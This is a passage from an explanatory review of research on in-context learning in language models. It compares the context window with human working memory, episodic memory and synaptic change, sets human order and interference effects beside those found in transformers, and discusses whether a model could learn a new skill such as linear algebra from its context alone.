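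Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Networks trained on many similar tasks could learn new ones of the same kind, but they needed many varied tasks to generalise to the whole space of tasks. However, Azizian and Hasan show mathematically that including more extreme tasks in the training data helps a model identify an unfamiliar task but makes it generalise worse when training data are scarce.

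### Simpler methods do it too

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, showed that kernel regression, a much simpler method, can learn linear rules in context. Kernel regression predicts an answer by combining the training answers according to a fixed measure of similarity. It has no attention and cannot learn new ways to represent its input. In this study, each training item was a whole prompt, made up of several examples and a question.

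Kernel regression learns simple patterns before complicated ones. It first predicted from the average of the training rules. With more data it learned a term proportional to

Σ y_i (x_i · x),

where x_i and y_i are the examples and x is the new input. This is the same sum that the first layer computed in the worked example of gradient descent, and it works for new rules as well as old ones. More complicated terms then pull the prediction towards the nearest rule from training, and the ability to handle new rules declines.

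Turnbull and Simon conclude that, in this setting, generalising is an unfinished stage of memorising. A method can therefore gain and lose in-context learning without two competing circuits, so a rise and fall is weak evidence, on its own, for such competition. Singh and colleagues may still be right about their transformers, where they could see the first layer change.

The number of tasks mattered less than their statistical pattern. A simple network with fixed features generalised from only four rules in three dimensions because the researchers had spaced them evenly. It had not begun to memorise after a billion training samples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 rules that differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. The transformer kept generalising throughout training when they removed the kurtosis that distinguishes memorising from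 generalising, and began memorising later than usual when they removed only part of it. The theory covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs, so it may not extend to what language models learn from text.

### What the trade-off shows about evolution

Experiments by Ku and colleagues support the evolution mapping at the level of function. Stability and reliable cues affect the balance between weights and context much as they affect the balance between genes and plasticity. In both cases, the slow process also creates the capacity for the fast one.

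They do not show that gradient descent works as natural selection does, and Ku and colleagues do not claim this. Waddington needed a varied population of flies and changed it by choosing which ones bred, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight in a single network. Kernel regression has even less in common with evolving organisms, yet it too generalises before it memorises.

Plasticity is also broader than learning. A water flea's genes already provide for both body forms, and the chemicals only determine which develops. This resembles a model recognising a familiar task more than a person learning a trade that none of their ancestors practised. For Buckman's mapping to hold, context must do for a model what years of experience do for a person, and labelling characters or fitting a wave is a small part of that.

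The same trade-off can also arise within one lifetime. It makes sense to memorise a friend's birthday but to check the weather forecast each morning. Chan and colleagues compare a transformer's weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually, and its context window to the hippocampus, which stores recent experiences. The same person has both brain regions, so the comparison fits the lifetime mapping. The results of Ku and colleagues are also compatible with that mapping.

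## Is the context window more like working memory or like changing synapses?

Some researchers compare the context window to the hippocampus. Others compare it to working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, or to synapses that change quickly. The choice affects whether in-context learning can correspond to lifetime learning in the evolution mapping, because nobody could learn a trade with working memory alone.

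### How people hold and keep information

Working memory holds information while a person uses it, such as a phone number between reading and dialling. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks, or meaningful groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks.

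The contents of working memory last for seconds. The main explanation is that neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, keep firing after the item has gone. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* notes that errors are more likely when this firing is weaker. In a rival theory, brief changes in synapses store the item while the neurons are quiet. These changes fade in about a second unless something reactivates them, according to *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*. So working memory may also depend partly on changing synapses.

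Episodic memory records events from a particular time and place, such as a first day at work. It can last for decades and has no known limit on how many events it can hold. Forming these memories depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus stores an index to patterns of activity in the neocortex, where the memory's content is stored.

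Synaptic plasticity is the mechanism behind lasting memories of all kinds. Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024) describe in *Memory persistence* how learning strengthens some synapses (long-term potentiation) and weakens others (long-term depression). Nerve cells then activate genes and build proteins that make the changes last. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates that a single synapse stores only 1.9 to 3.4 bits, based on the size of the spine, the small bump on the receiving cell. But a cubic centimetre of cortex has about 500 billion synapses.

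Memories that at first need the hippocampus can be retrieved without it after weeks or months, a process called systems consolidation. Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. In 1953, surgeons treated a patient's epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, but he remembered much of his life before the operation. He could still repeat a short list of digits if nothing distracted him (Allen, 2018, *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*). Patients like him can also learn new skills through practice.

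Because old memories survive such damage, the hippocampus can't be their only store. But memories probably don't transfer to the cortex as neatly as this suggests. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024) reassessed published cases of brain trauma in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, and more than half of the data did not fit the standard pattern, in which older memories are more likely to survive. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* also describes evidence that the hippocampus remains active in recalling old memories.

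### Hazy weights and a clear context

Karpathy likens the key-value cache to working memory because the network can access its contents directly. He told Patel that the knowledge in a model's weights is only a "hazy recollection" of its training text, like a person's memory of something read a year ago. A model asked about a book often gives a roughly right answer, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context.

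Simple arithmetic reproduces Patel's figures for Llama 3. With 16 bits for each weight, the model has

70 × 10⁹ × 16 / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of weight per training token. For the cache, the model has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores eight keys and eight values for every token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The cache therefore grows by

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

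or 320 kilobytes, per token. That is 2.6 million bits, about 35 million times the first figure.

The ratio compares storage space, not learning. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token whether the text is a proof or a random string, and it would do the same in an untrained network. At this rate, the cache for about 430,000 tokens, or roughly five novels, would be as large as all the weights, but the model would not have learned as much from those novels as from its whole training. The figure for the weights is also an average over very repetitive text. Millions of sentences can contribute to the same knowledge of grammar, which helps with every later text, while a cache entry affects only the context it belongs to.

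### Where working memory fits badly

The most obvious difference from working memory is capacity. A window of a million tokens holds the exact wording of several long books, while human working memory holds about four chunks. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave nine language models memory tasks designed for people, and the models scored close to the maximum. To make a model perform more like a person, the researchers had to make it answer from a separate store with only four entries.

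The contents of a context also last much longer than those of working memory. H.M. lost a list of digits as soon as something distracted him, but a model can answer many unrelated questions and still quote the first line of the conversation. An agent can work in the same context for days.

Working memory also involves control over its contents. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer, whereas people select, maintain and transform what they have in mind. This description understates what models do when they reason in writing, since they add intermediate results to the context and can restate what matters. But they usually don't remove text that has become irrelevant.

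Old material can therefore get in the way. Gong (2026) studied this in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* using the N-back task, a standard test of working memory. The model sees a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Like people, models do worse as N grows, even though the whole series stays in their context.

Gong examined the internals of 15 models with up to 14 billion weights to find out why. When the models missed a match, the attention heads most important for the task had usually attended to the right letter, and attended elsewhere on only 7% to 16% of misses. The models' activations also contained the information needed to reject a letter that matched at the wrong distance. With N = 2, a simple classifier could use these activations to separate such false matches from true ones almost perfectly, while the models'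 answers did so only slightly better than chance.

Gong then partly removed the identities of all the earlier letters except the correct one from the models' activations. This improved performance in 42 of 43 tests, whereas making attention more selective barely helped. After the removal, the largest model did better at three places back than it normally did at two. The models are small by current standards, but their difficulty came from interference between items, not from a shortage of space. *Unable to Forget* (2025) likewise found that a longer context window does not by itself make a model better at handling interference.

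### Episodic memory as a closer match

Interference also limits human long-term memory. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* that people forget mainly because they can't find a memory, not because it is gone. In one experiment they cite, people saw several lists of words and had to recall the list before the latest one. How well they did depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not on the length of the list after it. If new words pushed out old ones, a longer final list should have made recall worse.

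Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain separates keys from values, much as attention does. The hippocampus would store the keys, which need to be easy to tell apart, and the neocortex would store the values, which need to preserve the content. A book's index similarly helps a reader find a page without containing the page's text. This could explain why people with a word on the tip of their tongue know that they know it, since the cue would have matched a key without retrieving the value.

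There is also evidence from rats. Animals that had received a shock in one box later came to fear a different box as well. A brief return to the first box made their fear specific to that box again, unless their hippocampus was damaged. Gershman and colleagues interpret the return as a precise cue that activates the right key.

Attention closely resembles episodic memory in other ways too. A context can hold many separate events in order, and attention can retrieve one from a partial cue. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that induction heads work much like an established model of how people recall lists.

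But retrieval can change a human memory, whereas attention leaves the entries in the cache as they were. Merlo and colleagues describe how recalling an event can make the memory temporarily open to revision, and how recalling some items can make related ones harder to remember. Human memory also tends to deteriorate gradually, while a model loses access to whatever falls outside its window. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) found that agents failed abruptly once the facts they needed spanned more than the window could hold.

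The largest difference between models and people is what happens after a session ends. Karpathy told Patel that he sees no obvious counterpart of the hippocampus in language models. He thinks that a person builds up something like a context window during the day and distils it into the brain's "weights" during sleep, a step that models lack. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a model that relies on saved notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A model remembers far more within a session than an amnesic patient does, but it keeps less between sessions, because its weights don't change, whereas the patient can still improve at a skill with practice.

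### When activations act as weights

The contrast between activations and synapses is less sharp than it looks. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show that linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can be written exactly as a network whose weights change with every token. Let k_j and v_j be the key and value of token j, and q the current query. Linear attention adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query:

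y = Σ v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ v_j k_j^T) q = W_t q.

The sum in brackets is a matrix, W_t, and each new token updates it by a simple rule:

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_t^T.

The model can therefore discard the earlier keys and values and keep only W_t. The entries of W_t are called fast weights, while the slow weights that produce the keys, values and queries stay fixed after training. The update resembles Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. This weight change can take place in the network, unlike the hypothetical one that Dherin and colleagues calculate for ordinary transformers.

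A small example shows what the softmax adds. Suppose a model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then 7 under (0, 1), and finally 10 under (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. Simple addition gives W = (11, 15), so a query for the first key returns 11 instead of 5. The delta rule improves on this by storing only the difference between the new value and what W already returns for the new key. Softmax attention keeps all three pairs and can strongly favour the best match. In the last row of the table, the matches are multiplied by 10 before the softmax is applied.

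| Method | Query (1, 0), correct value 5 | Query (0, 1), correct value 7 | Query (0.6, 0.8), correct value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, simple addition | 11 | 15 | 18.6 |
| Fast weights, delta rule | 5.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Softmax attention | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |

Fast weights take up a fixed amount of space, so the associations they store interfere with one another more as the text gets longer. Softmax attention avoids much of this interference by storing every key-value pair, but its cache grows with the text. The exact equivalence therefore doesn't cover standard transformers.

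The comparison also works in reverse, since ordinary weights can be described as a memory of examples. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as an attention-like lookup over its training history, where the keys are the past inputs and the values are the error signals they produced.

Brains may also learn without changing their synapses. People can adjust to a mistake or an instruction faster than lasting synaptic change seems to allow. *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2024) describes a model in which the activity of one group of neurons serves as "virtual weights" for another. This works through gain modulation, in which one input to a neuron multiplies its response to another input.

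Capone and Falorsi first trained the network to imitate the steps of a learning algorithm on a few tasks, a phase they compare to development or evolution, and then held all its synapses fixed. After training on waves of five frequencies, the network could use its errors to adjust to waves of other frequencies. In another test, it switched to a new rule after a single error, while the performance of a version that relied on local synaptic changes fell to chance. These simulations show only that a brain could learn this way.

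If fast weight changes had a large advantage over activations, adding them to a transformer should help. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, tried this with two kinds of plasticity, a Hebbian rule and gradient steps to reduce an error that the model computed from its own outputs. The model also learned when to make large or small changes.

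The benefits of plasticity were small. When the models copied five symbols after a delay, they recalled 74.5% with gradient-based plasticity, 72.7% with Hebbian plasticity and 72.1% with neither. Hebbian plasticity did best at sorting images into five classes after one example of each, but it scored only 32% and 24% on two sets of images, where guessing gives 20%. The plain transformer was best at learning which reward went with which cue. Each result comes from only three small training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models. The fast weights returned to zero before each new sequence, so the added plasticity gave the models no memory beyond a single context.

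### Could any of these do the work of a lifetime?

If context is working memory, it can't replace a lifetime of learning. The amnesia patient H.M. had a normal working memory and could draw on what he had learned before his operation, but he couldn't build up new knowledge of facts and events. Similarly, a longer window would let a model use more information at once but wouldn't let it build up experience. This fits the lifetime mapping, but modern context windows hold so much, for so long, that the comparison with working memory is hard to defend.

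Episodic memory is more compatible with Buckman's view, since a model could learn a job by keeping a record of its work and consulting it. In people, however, slow learning in the cortex also turns many experiences into general knowledge. Allen describes people with hippocampal damage from birth or infancy who have acquired factual knowledge over the years despite poor memory for events. A deployed model, by contrast, has a detailed record but no slow learning. It has to work out general lessons from the record each time it uses them, or write them down and rely on the notes.

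The fast-weight account best supports the comparison between training and evolution. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing fast weights to learning in the brain, and the training of slow weights to the evolution that gave the brain its ability to learn. On this account, a model can learn in context even though its weights are fixed. But synapses can preserve what a person learns for decades. To match this, a model would have to keep a lifetime of experience available in its context, and find and use the right part of it among far more competing memories than the N-back task involves.

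## Does in-context learning show the patterns found in human learning?

Even a model that could keep a lifetime of experience in its context might learn from it quite differently from a person. Success on the same task can't settle whether it does, because any competent method will reach the right answer, as when a calculator and a child both work out 7 × 8. Mistakes depend more on the method. So does the effect of presenting the same examples in a different order, since a learner that simply weighed all the evidence would do equally well with either order. If people and models both learn better from the same order, their methods are more likely to have something in common.

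People and networks can still make the same mistakes because of the task, even if they learn differently. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to classify pictures of bugs as good or bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. People who saw the bugs in mixed order got the exceptions right only 44% of the time at first, which is worse than guessing, because many applied the simple rule to them. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's sequence of bugs, and the networks showed the same bias. But many kinds of learner will learn a rule that works for three quarters of the cases.

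The response to order is better evidence. By the final test, 65% of people had learned both the rule and the exceptions when the exceptions were introduced gradually, 44% when the order was mixed, and 19% when most exceptions came early. The figures for the networks were 51%, 41% and 29%. Rubruck and colleagues had tuned the networks to match human accuracy, but introducing exceptions gradually helped in 34 of the 35 settings tested. However, these networks learned by changing their weights, so the results are not evidence about in-context learning.

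### Blocked and interleaved practice

Russin and colleagues studied both kinds of learning in one network. They started from an experiment by Noh and colleagues (2016), in which people sorted items into two categories. The items differed in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. A simple rule about one feature was enough in one version of the task, while in the other both features mattered and no simple rule worked. Some people practised in blocks, with all of one category before the other, and the rest saw the two categories interleaved at random. Blocks worked better by 0.47 standard deviations when there was a simple rule, and interleaving worked better by 0.33 standard deviations when there wasn't.

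Psychologists often explain such results with two separate systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that learns by gradual adjustment. Russin and colleagues asked whether one transformer could produce both effects. They turned the task into text with 64 possible items and used 32 as labelled examples.

A transformer that started from random weights and learned only by changing them did much better with interleaving than with blocks. With blocks, learning the second category erased what the network had learned about the first, and it ended with 50% of its practice items right. The researchers then trained other transformers on 12,000 sorting tasks so that they could learn new ones in context. With their weights frozen, these networks did better with blocks if the new task had a simple rule.

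When the researchers let the weights change again, the same networks showed both human effects. If a network can work out the rule from its context, it makes few errors, so gradient descent changes the weights very little. If it can't, large errors cause large changes to the weights, and blocked practice leads to forgetting. The better order of practice therefore depends on whether the network learns mostly from its context or mostly through weight changes.

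### Combining what was learned

The second task tested compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In a study by Dekker and colleagues (2022), people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, where colour determined one coordinate and the animal determined the other. Someone who knows that blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen one.

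People saw only nine of the grid's 25 combinations, those in one row and one column. Of the 58 people who saw the row and the column in separate blocks, 47 could place the other 16 combinations, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the same nine in random order.

Transformers that used only in-weight learning learned the nine examples but could not place the rest. Transformers trained to learn such tasks in context placed all of them after being given the examples in blocks. The network accuracies in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024).

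| Learner | Task and measure | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Grid, share who generalised | 81% | 60% |
| Network, in context | Simple-rule categories, new items | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Network, in context | Two-feature categories, new items | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Network, in context | Grid, new combinations | 100% | 23.3% |
| Network, in weights only | Simple-rule categories, practised items | 50% | 100% |
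| Network, in weights only | Grid, practised combinations | 44.6% | 100% |
| Network, both kinds of learning | Two-feature categories, practised items | 61.8% | 100% |
| Llama 2, in context | Grid, new combinations | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5, in context | Grid, new combinations | 96.3% | 78.8% |

The small networks learned better from blocked examples because all 12,000 of their training tasks had simple rules and blocked examples. When the researchers instead trained networks on a rotated grid, where colour and animal each affected both coordinates, the networks learned that grid better from blocked examples. The experiment therefore shows that one network can reproduce the human pattern, but not that the pattern arises without training that favours it.

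The two language models partly fill this gap because nobody had trained them on such tasks. Llama 2's advantage with blocks was statistically significant, but GPT-3.5's was not on its own, because the researchers had collected only 80 answers for each order.

The effects also differ in size. People gained modestly from interleaving, while networks that practised in blocks could lose the first category entirely. Russin and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus protects people from most such forgetting by storing experiences in patterns that overlap little. The networks also do better with interleaving on the rotated grid. Dekker and colleagues did not test this prediction in people.

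People, small networks and language models also all did worse when the nine examples lay on the grid's two diagonals. This match is weaker evidence that they learn alike, because almost any learner would find these examples harder. Colour and animal change together along a diagonal, so a learner can't tell from it which of them sets which coordinate.

### Flexibility against retention

People learn new associations almost at once when there are few enough to hold in working memory. When there are more, people take longer to learn them but remember them better afterwards. Recordings of brain activity suggest that this is because the prediction-error signals that drive slower, lasting learning are weaker when working memory is handling the task.

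Russin and colleagues simulated a heavier memory load by randomly preventing their networks from attending to some of the examples in the context. The more examples they blocked, the worse the networks generalised and the more errors they made in training. Those errors led to larger weight changes, which improved the networks' performance on a later test without any context. The networks were not trained to show this trade-off. It follows from combining a fast way of learning with a slow one that depends on errors, which suggests that people and the networks share this arrangement rather than a mechanism.

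### Repetition and variety

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested whether people, like transformers, use the context after varied training and memorise after repetitive training. Across several experiments, 530 people saw rings of seven pictures and seven numbers with a picture in the middle, and had to choose the number that belonged to the middle picture. During training, this picture also appeared in the ring, and the right number was always three steps clockwise from it. People could either discover this rule or memorise the number for each picture.

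The researchers varied repetition with an exponent α, which works like the exponent s in Chan and colleagues' experiments. At α = 0, each of the 150 training trials asked about a new picture, while at α = 4, 139 of them asked about the same one. Everyone then took one test with new pictures, which required the rule, and another with old pictures that were missing from the ring, which required memory.

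| Training | People, rule test | People, memory test | Transformers, rule test | Transformers, memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% | About 100% | About 10% |
| Heavy repetition (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% | About 10% | About 100% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. People and transformers switched strategy at around α = 1, and very few learned both strategies. Averaging over many networks can hide this, because at α = 1 some transformers learned the rule and others memorised, so the group as a whole seemed to do both. But when half the trials used new pictures and half came from a repetitive set, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both.

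Two other types of network learned the training trials but never picked up the rule, so the match between people and transformers isn't simply a result of the task. In a further experiment on how people found the answer, participants saw a blurred screen and moved a small clear window over it with the mouse. Those who had trained without repetition usually found the matching picture and then moved to the number three steps on. The transformer used a similar pair of operations, but it linked every picture to its number at once, whereas people linked only the one they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers run the same algorithm.

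People and transformers differed when the varied and repetitive trials came in separate phases. People who began with variety did better on the rule test than people who began with repetition, and remembered the pictures just as well. Transformers forgot their first strategy while learning the second, whichever came first. Networks can still benefit from a good order, as Rubruck and colleagues' networks did.

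### Recalling a list

When people recall a list of words in any order they like, they tend to follow one word with another that was near it on the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Li and colleagues compared induction heads with an influential explanation of this habit, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR). In CMR, a person studying a list has a mental context that changes with each word:

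t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

Here t_i is the context after word i, t_i^IN is what that word contributes, β sets the size of the contribution, and ρ keeps the context's overall strength constant. In the simplest version with β = 0.7, the latest word has a weight of 0.7, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back its context, which brings back its neighbours. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and recall follows the order of the list exactly.

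One kind of induction circuit has the same two steps. An early head retrieves the position where the current token last occurred, and the induction head uses that position to find what came next. Li and colleagues compared the two by giving language models random sequences repeated twice and fitting CMR to the attention of each head. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were similar to those for people. The 12 models included GPT-2 small, several from the Pythia family, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

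In most of the models Li and colleagues tested, removing the 10% of attention heads that best fit CMR harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads. They note that these heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

The resemblance is much weaker in models' predictions. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models 500 words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. On average over 5,000 shuffles, five of the models clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one in the list, without the gradual decline on both sides that people show. The base version of Gemma 2 gave that next word a probability of 7.1%, which fell to 0.2% when the researchers removed 100 induction heads. In the two Llama models, the probabilities were nearly flat.

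In CMR's terms, these predictions look like recall with β close to 1. The difference from people may come partly from the task, since a model that predicts text has to predict the exact next word, while people in free recall can report items in any order. Some of a model's parts therefore fit the human pattern better than its behaviour does.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that models, like people, recall the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. Some of the models that Bajaj and colleagues tested also slightly favoured the most recent words.

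### Interference from earlier material

When people learn a new partner for an old word, the new pair usually disrupts their memory of the old pair more than the old pair disrupts their memory of the new one, although this depends on the experiment. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found the opposite in all 39 language models they compared. The models read a stream in which each of 46 categories kept receiving new values. The value for visual art, for example, might change from impressionism to baroque. The models then had to give either the first value or the latest.

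With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest. When they missed the latest value, they most often gave an earlier one from the same category, but when they missed the first, they most often gave no value.

The size of the gap varied greatly between models. On a score combining all difficulty levels, OpenAI's o1 did 8.5 times as well on first values as on latest ones, GPT-5 did 1.9 times as well, and Claude Opus 4.5 did only 1.05 times as well. Transformers therefore do not always have a strong bias towards early material.

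*Unable to Forget* describes two other differences. As outdated values accumulate, people's accuracy falls and then levels off, but the accuracy of the models tested in 2025 kept falling towards zero. People can also disregard old items when told to, while telling the models to forget them had little effect.

Earlier tasks, like earlier facts, can interfere with later learning. When Rød and colleagues switched from a linear function to a quadratic one within a context, the error on the quadratic function grew with the number of linear examples before it. Each further quadratic example reduced the error by less than the one before. Networks trained on linear functions and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest, and those trained on both in random order recovered least.

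The rule never changed within a training sequence, so some persistence after a switch was a sensible response. People can be just as slow to adapt. Rubruck and colleagues mention experiments in which people who had learned that colour was irrelevant failed for hundreds of trials to notice that it now predicted the answer.

Other sensitivities look less human. Rød and colleagues cite studies in which a prompt's formatting affected performance, and the order of its examples sometimes mattered more than the choice of examples. Formatting would probably matter less to a person.

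### Do models only copy human patterns?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might reproduce patterns of human learning without learning as people do. Their training text may include descriptions of well-known memory experiments and their results. Human memory could also shape how people write, for example by leading them to put related examples together. Russin and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 learn better when related examples are grouped in blocks.

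This objection applies to their two language models and to the work of Li and colleagues. Training on text about psychology seems unlikely to give attention heads a human-like pattern on random tokens, but the structure of ordinary text could. However, the differences between models and people are evidence against simple copying. The models that Chattaraj and Raj tested were trained on a great deal of human writing and still showed the reverse of the usual human pattern of interference.

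Four of the studies avoid the objection, at least in part, because their networks started from random weights and trained on artificial tasks. They are the experiments by Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, Rubruck and colleagues, and Rød and colleagues, and the small-network experiments by Russin and colleagues. These networks can't copy human text, but researchers can still build in a resemblance to human learning through the training tasks, as happened with the preference for blocks. The strongest evidence is that people and transformers responded similarly to repetition and variety, because that experiment involved no human text and the researchers did not train the transformers to match people's answers.

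The transformers needed weight training to learn the three-step rule, and people learned it in 150 trials, so weight training here corresponds to a short practice session. That is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. Russin and colleagues' earlier training on 12,000 tasks is more ambiguous, since it could correspond to either evolution or childhood.

In these experiments, in-context learning alone showed only one of the two order effects found in human learning. It should show both if context does for a model what a lifetime does for a person. With frozen weights, no network or language model clearly benefited from interleaving when there was no simple rule. That benefit appeared only when the weights could change. A model with better training might show both effects in context, but so far the gradual side of human learning looks more like learning in the weights.

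## Can a model acquire a new skill in context, as a child or apprentice does?

People learn trades and sciences as well as word lists and grids. For the evolution mapping to hold, a model must be able to learn comparable skills in context. A fair test needs a skill missing from the model's training, since otherwise the context may only draw out what the model learned there. The skill should also rest on concepts that depend on one another, because a model can look up separate facts without connecting them. Finally, the test should require the model to apply the skill to problems that the teaching material doesn't solve.

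Children build such skills slowly. A child who can recite the numbers to ten usually learns what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three", and only then grasps how counting works in general. An apprentice tries a simple part of the job, sees how it turns out, takes correction and tries again. With practice and time for consolidation, the apprentice no longer has to concentrate on the early steps and can work on harder ones.

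### The linear algebra thought experiment

In 2026, Steven Byrnes, who compares training a model's weights to a lifetime of human learning, described a test of whether a model can acquire a new skill in context. Developers would train a language model on text without any linear algebra or anything that builds on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long its context window and however much it wrote while working.

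His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A month of study changes a student's brain before they return to that sentence, but a model's weights stay the same, so each forward pass has to process the book from scratch.

The key-value cache doesn't remove this limit. If h_t^ℓ is the result for token t after layer ℓ, then

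h_t^ℓ = f_ℓ(h_1^{ℓ−1}, …, h_t^{ℓ−1}).

Each layer can use only what the layer below has produced for the same token and earlier ones, so information moves only up through the network. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a chain of dependent steps can be at most 96 layers long, however long the text is. The network can work on many things in parallel, but it can't build a concept until it has the concepts that one depends on.

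Suppose a network needs eight layers to form each unfamiliar concept from the previous one. With 96 layers, it can form twelve such concepts in sequence, but then it has no layers left for solving a problem with them, and a longer textbook doesn't add any.

The same limit applies to learning by gradient descent in the forward pass. In the worked example with the rule y = 2x, each layer took one step, so a three-layer network could take only three steps however many examples it was given. Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by changing its weights over millions of games against itself. He accepts that in-context learning might reproduce what people learn in a minute, because people can't build many new concepts in a minute either.

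### Can writing make up for fixed depth?

A reader of Byrnes's argument replied that a model can reason over many forward passes. Each token it writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first layer of the next pass. With L layers and T written tokens, a chain of reasoning can therefore have up to T × L steps, or 96,000 for 96 layers and a thousand tokens. The model could work out what a matrix is and write a short explanation. When it processes that explanation, its early layers could form a usable representation of the idea. The model could then retrieve this representation from the cache when processing later tokens, so the cache would serve the same purpose as changed synapses in a student.

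In the illustration, the twelfth concept took all 96 layers. If a good written explanation let the network recover that concept in eight layers, 88 would remain for building on it.

Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbooks. The books already explain what a matrix is, and the next forward pass processes the books and notes together as one longer text. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a network that had not been trained on linear algebra. A student's notes work because learning has changed her by the time she reads them. If she could send them back to herself at the start of the course, she would still need weeks of study.

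The reader granted that current models are bad at this, and that text prediction alone may not build the circuits it requires. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, and for trying another explanation when one fails. Another participant pointed out that written text carries little information back to the first layer. A layer holds thousands of numbers for each token, but only the choice of one token, at most about 17 bits, gets back.

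Byrnes is right about a single pass. Whether his argument also limits a model that writes depends on how many layers a network needs to use a new concept, given the best possible explanation of it. Using a result often takes fewer steps than deriving it, as when people apply a formula without remembering the proof. The reply to Byrnes is strong in those cases. His argument is stronger for problems that need many new concepts at once, because the network must process an explanation of each concept before it can combine them.

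The main estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is that GPT-6 Astra, working without written reasoning, succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 7.2 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether a model can acquire a new skill in context unless the tasks required concepts that were missing from the weights.

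### Languages, laws and formal systems

The best-known attempt to teach a model from a book used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for translation from English into Kalamang, measured by overlap with a correct translation, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar at once, did about as well as that person.

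Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its grammar explanations and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The models had learned something new, since they couldn't translate Kalamang without the materials. But matching words and phrases to examples is different from understanding an explanation and applying it, as Byrnes's test requires.

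The invented laws, rules and manuals of *CL-bench* come closer to that test. Dou and colleagues found that results varied widely with the kind of material. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required them to find and apply explicit legal or regulatory provisions, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical formalisms. On tasks that required discovering a law from data or working within a simulated environment, the models averaged 11.8%. Each model misused something from the context in at least 60% of its failures.

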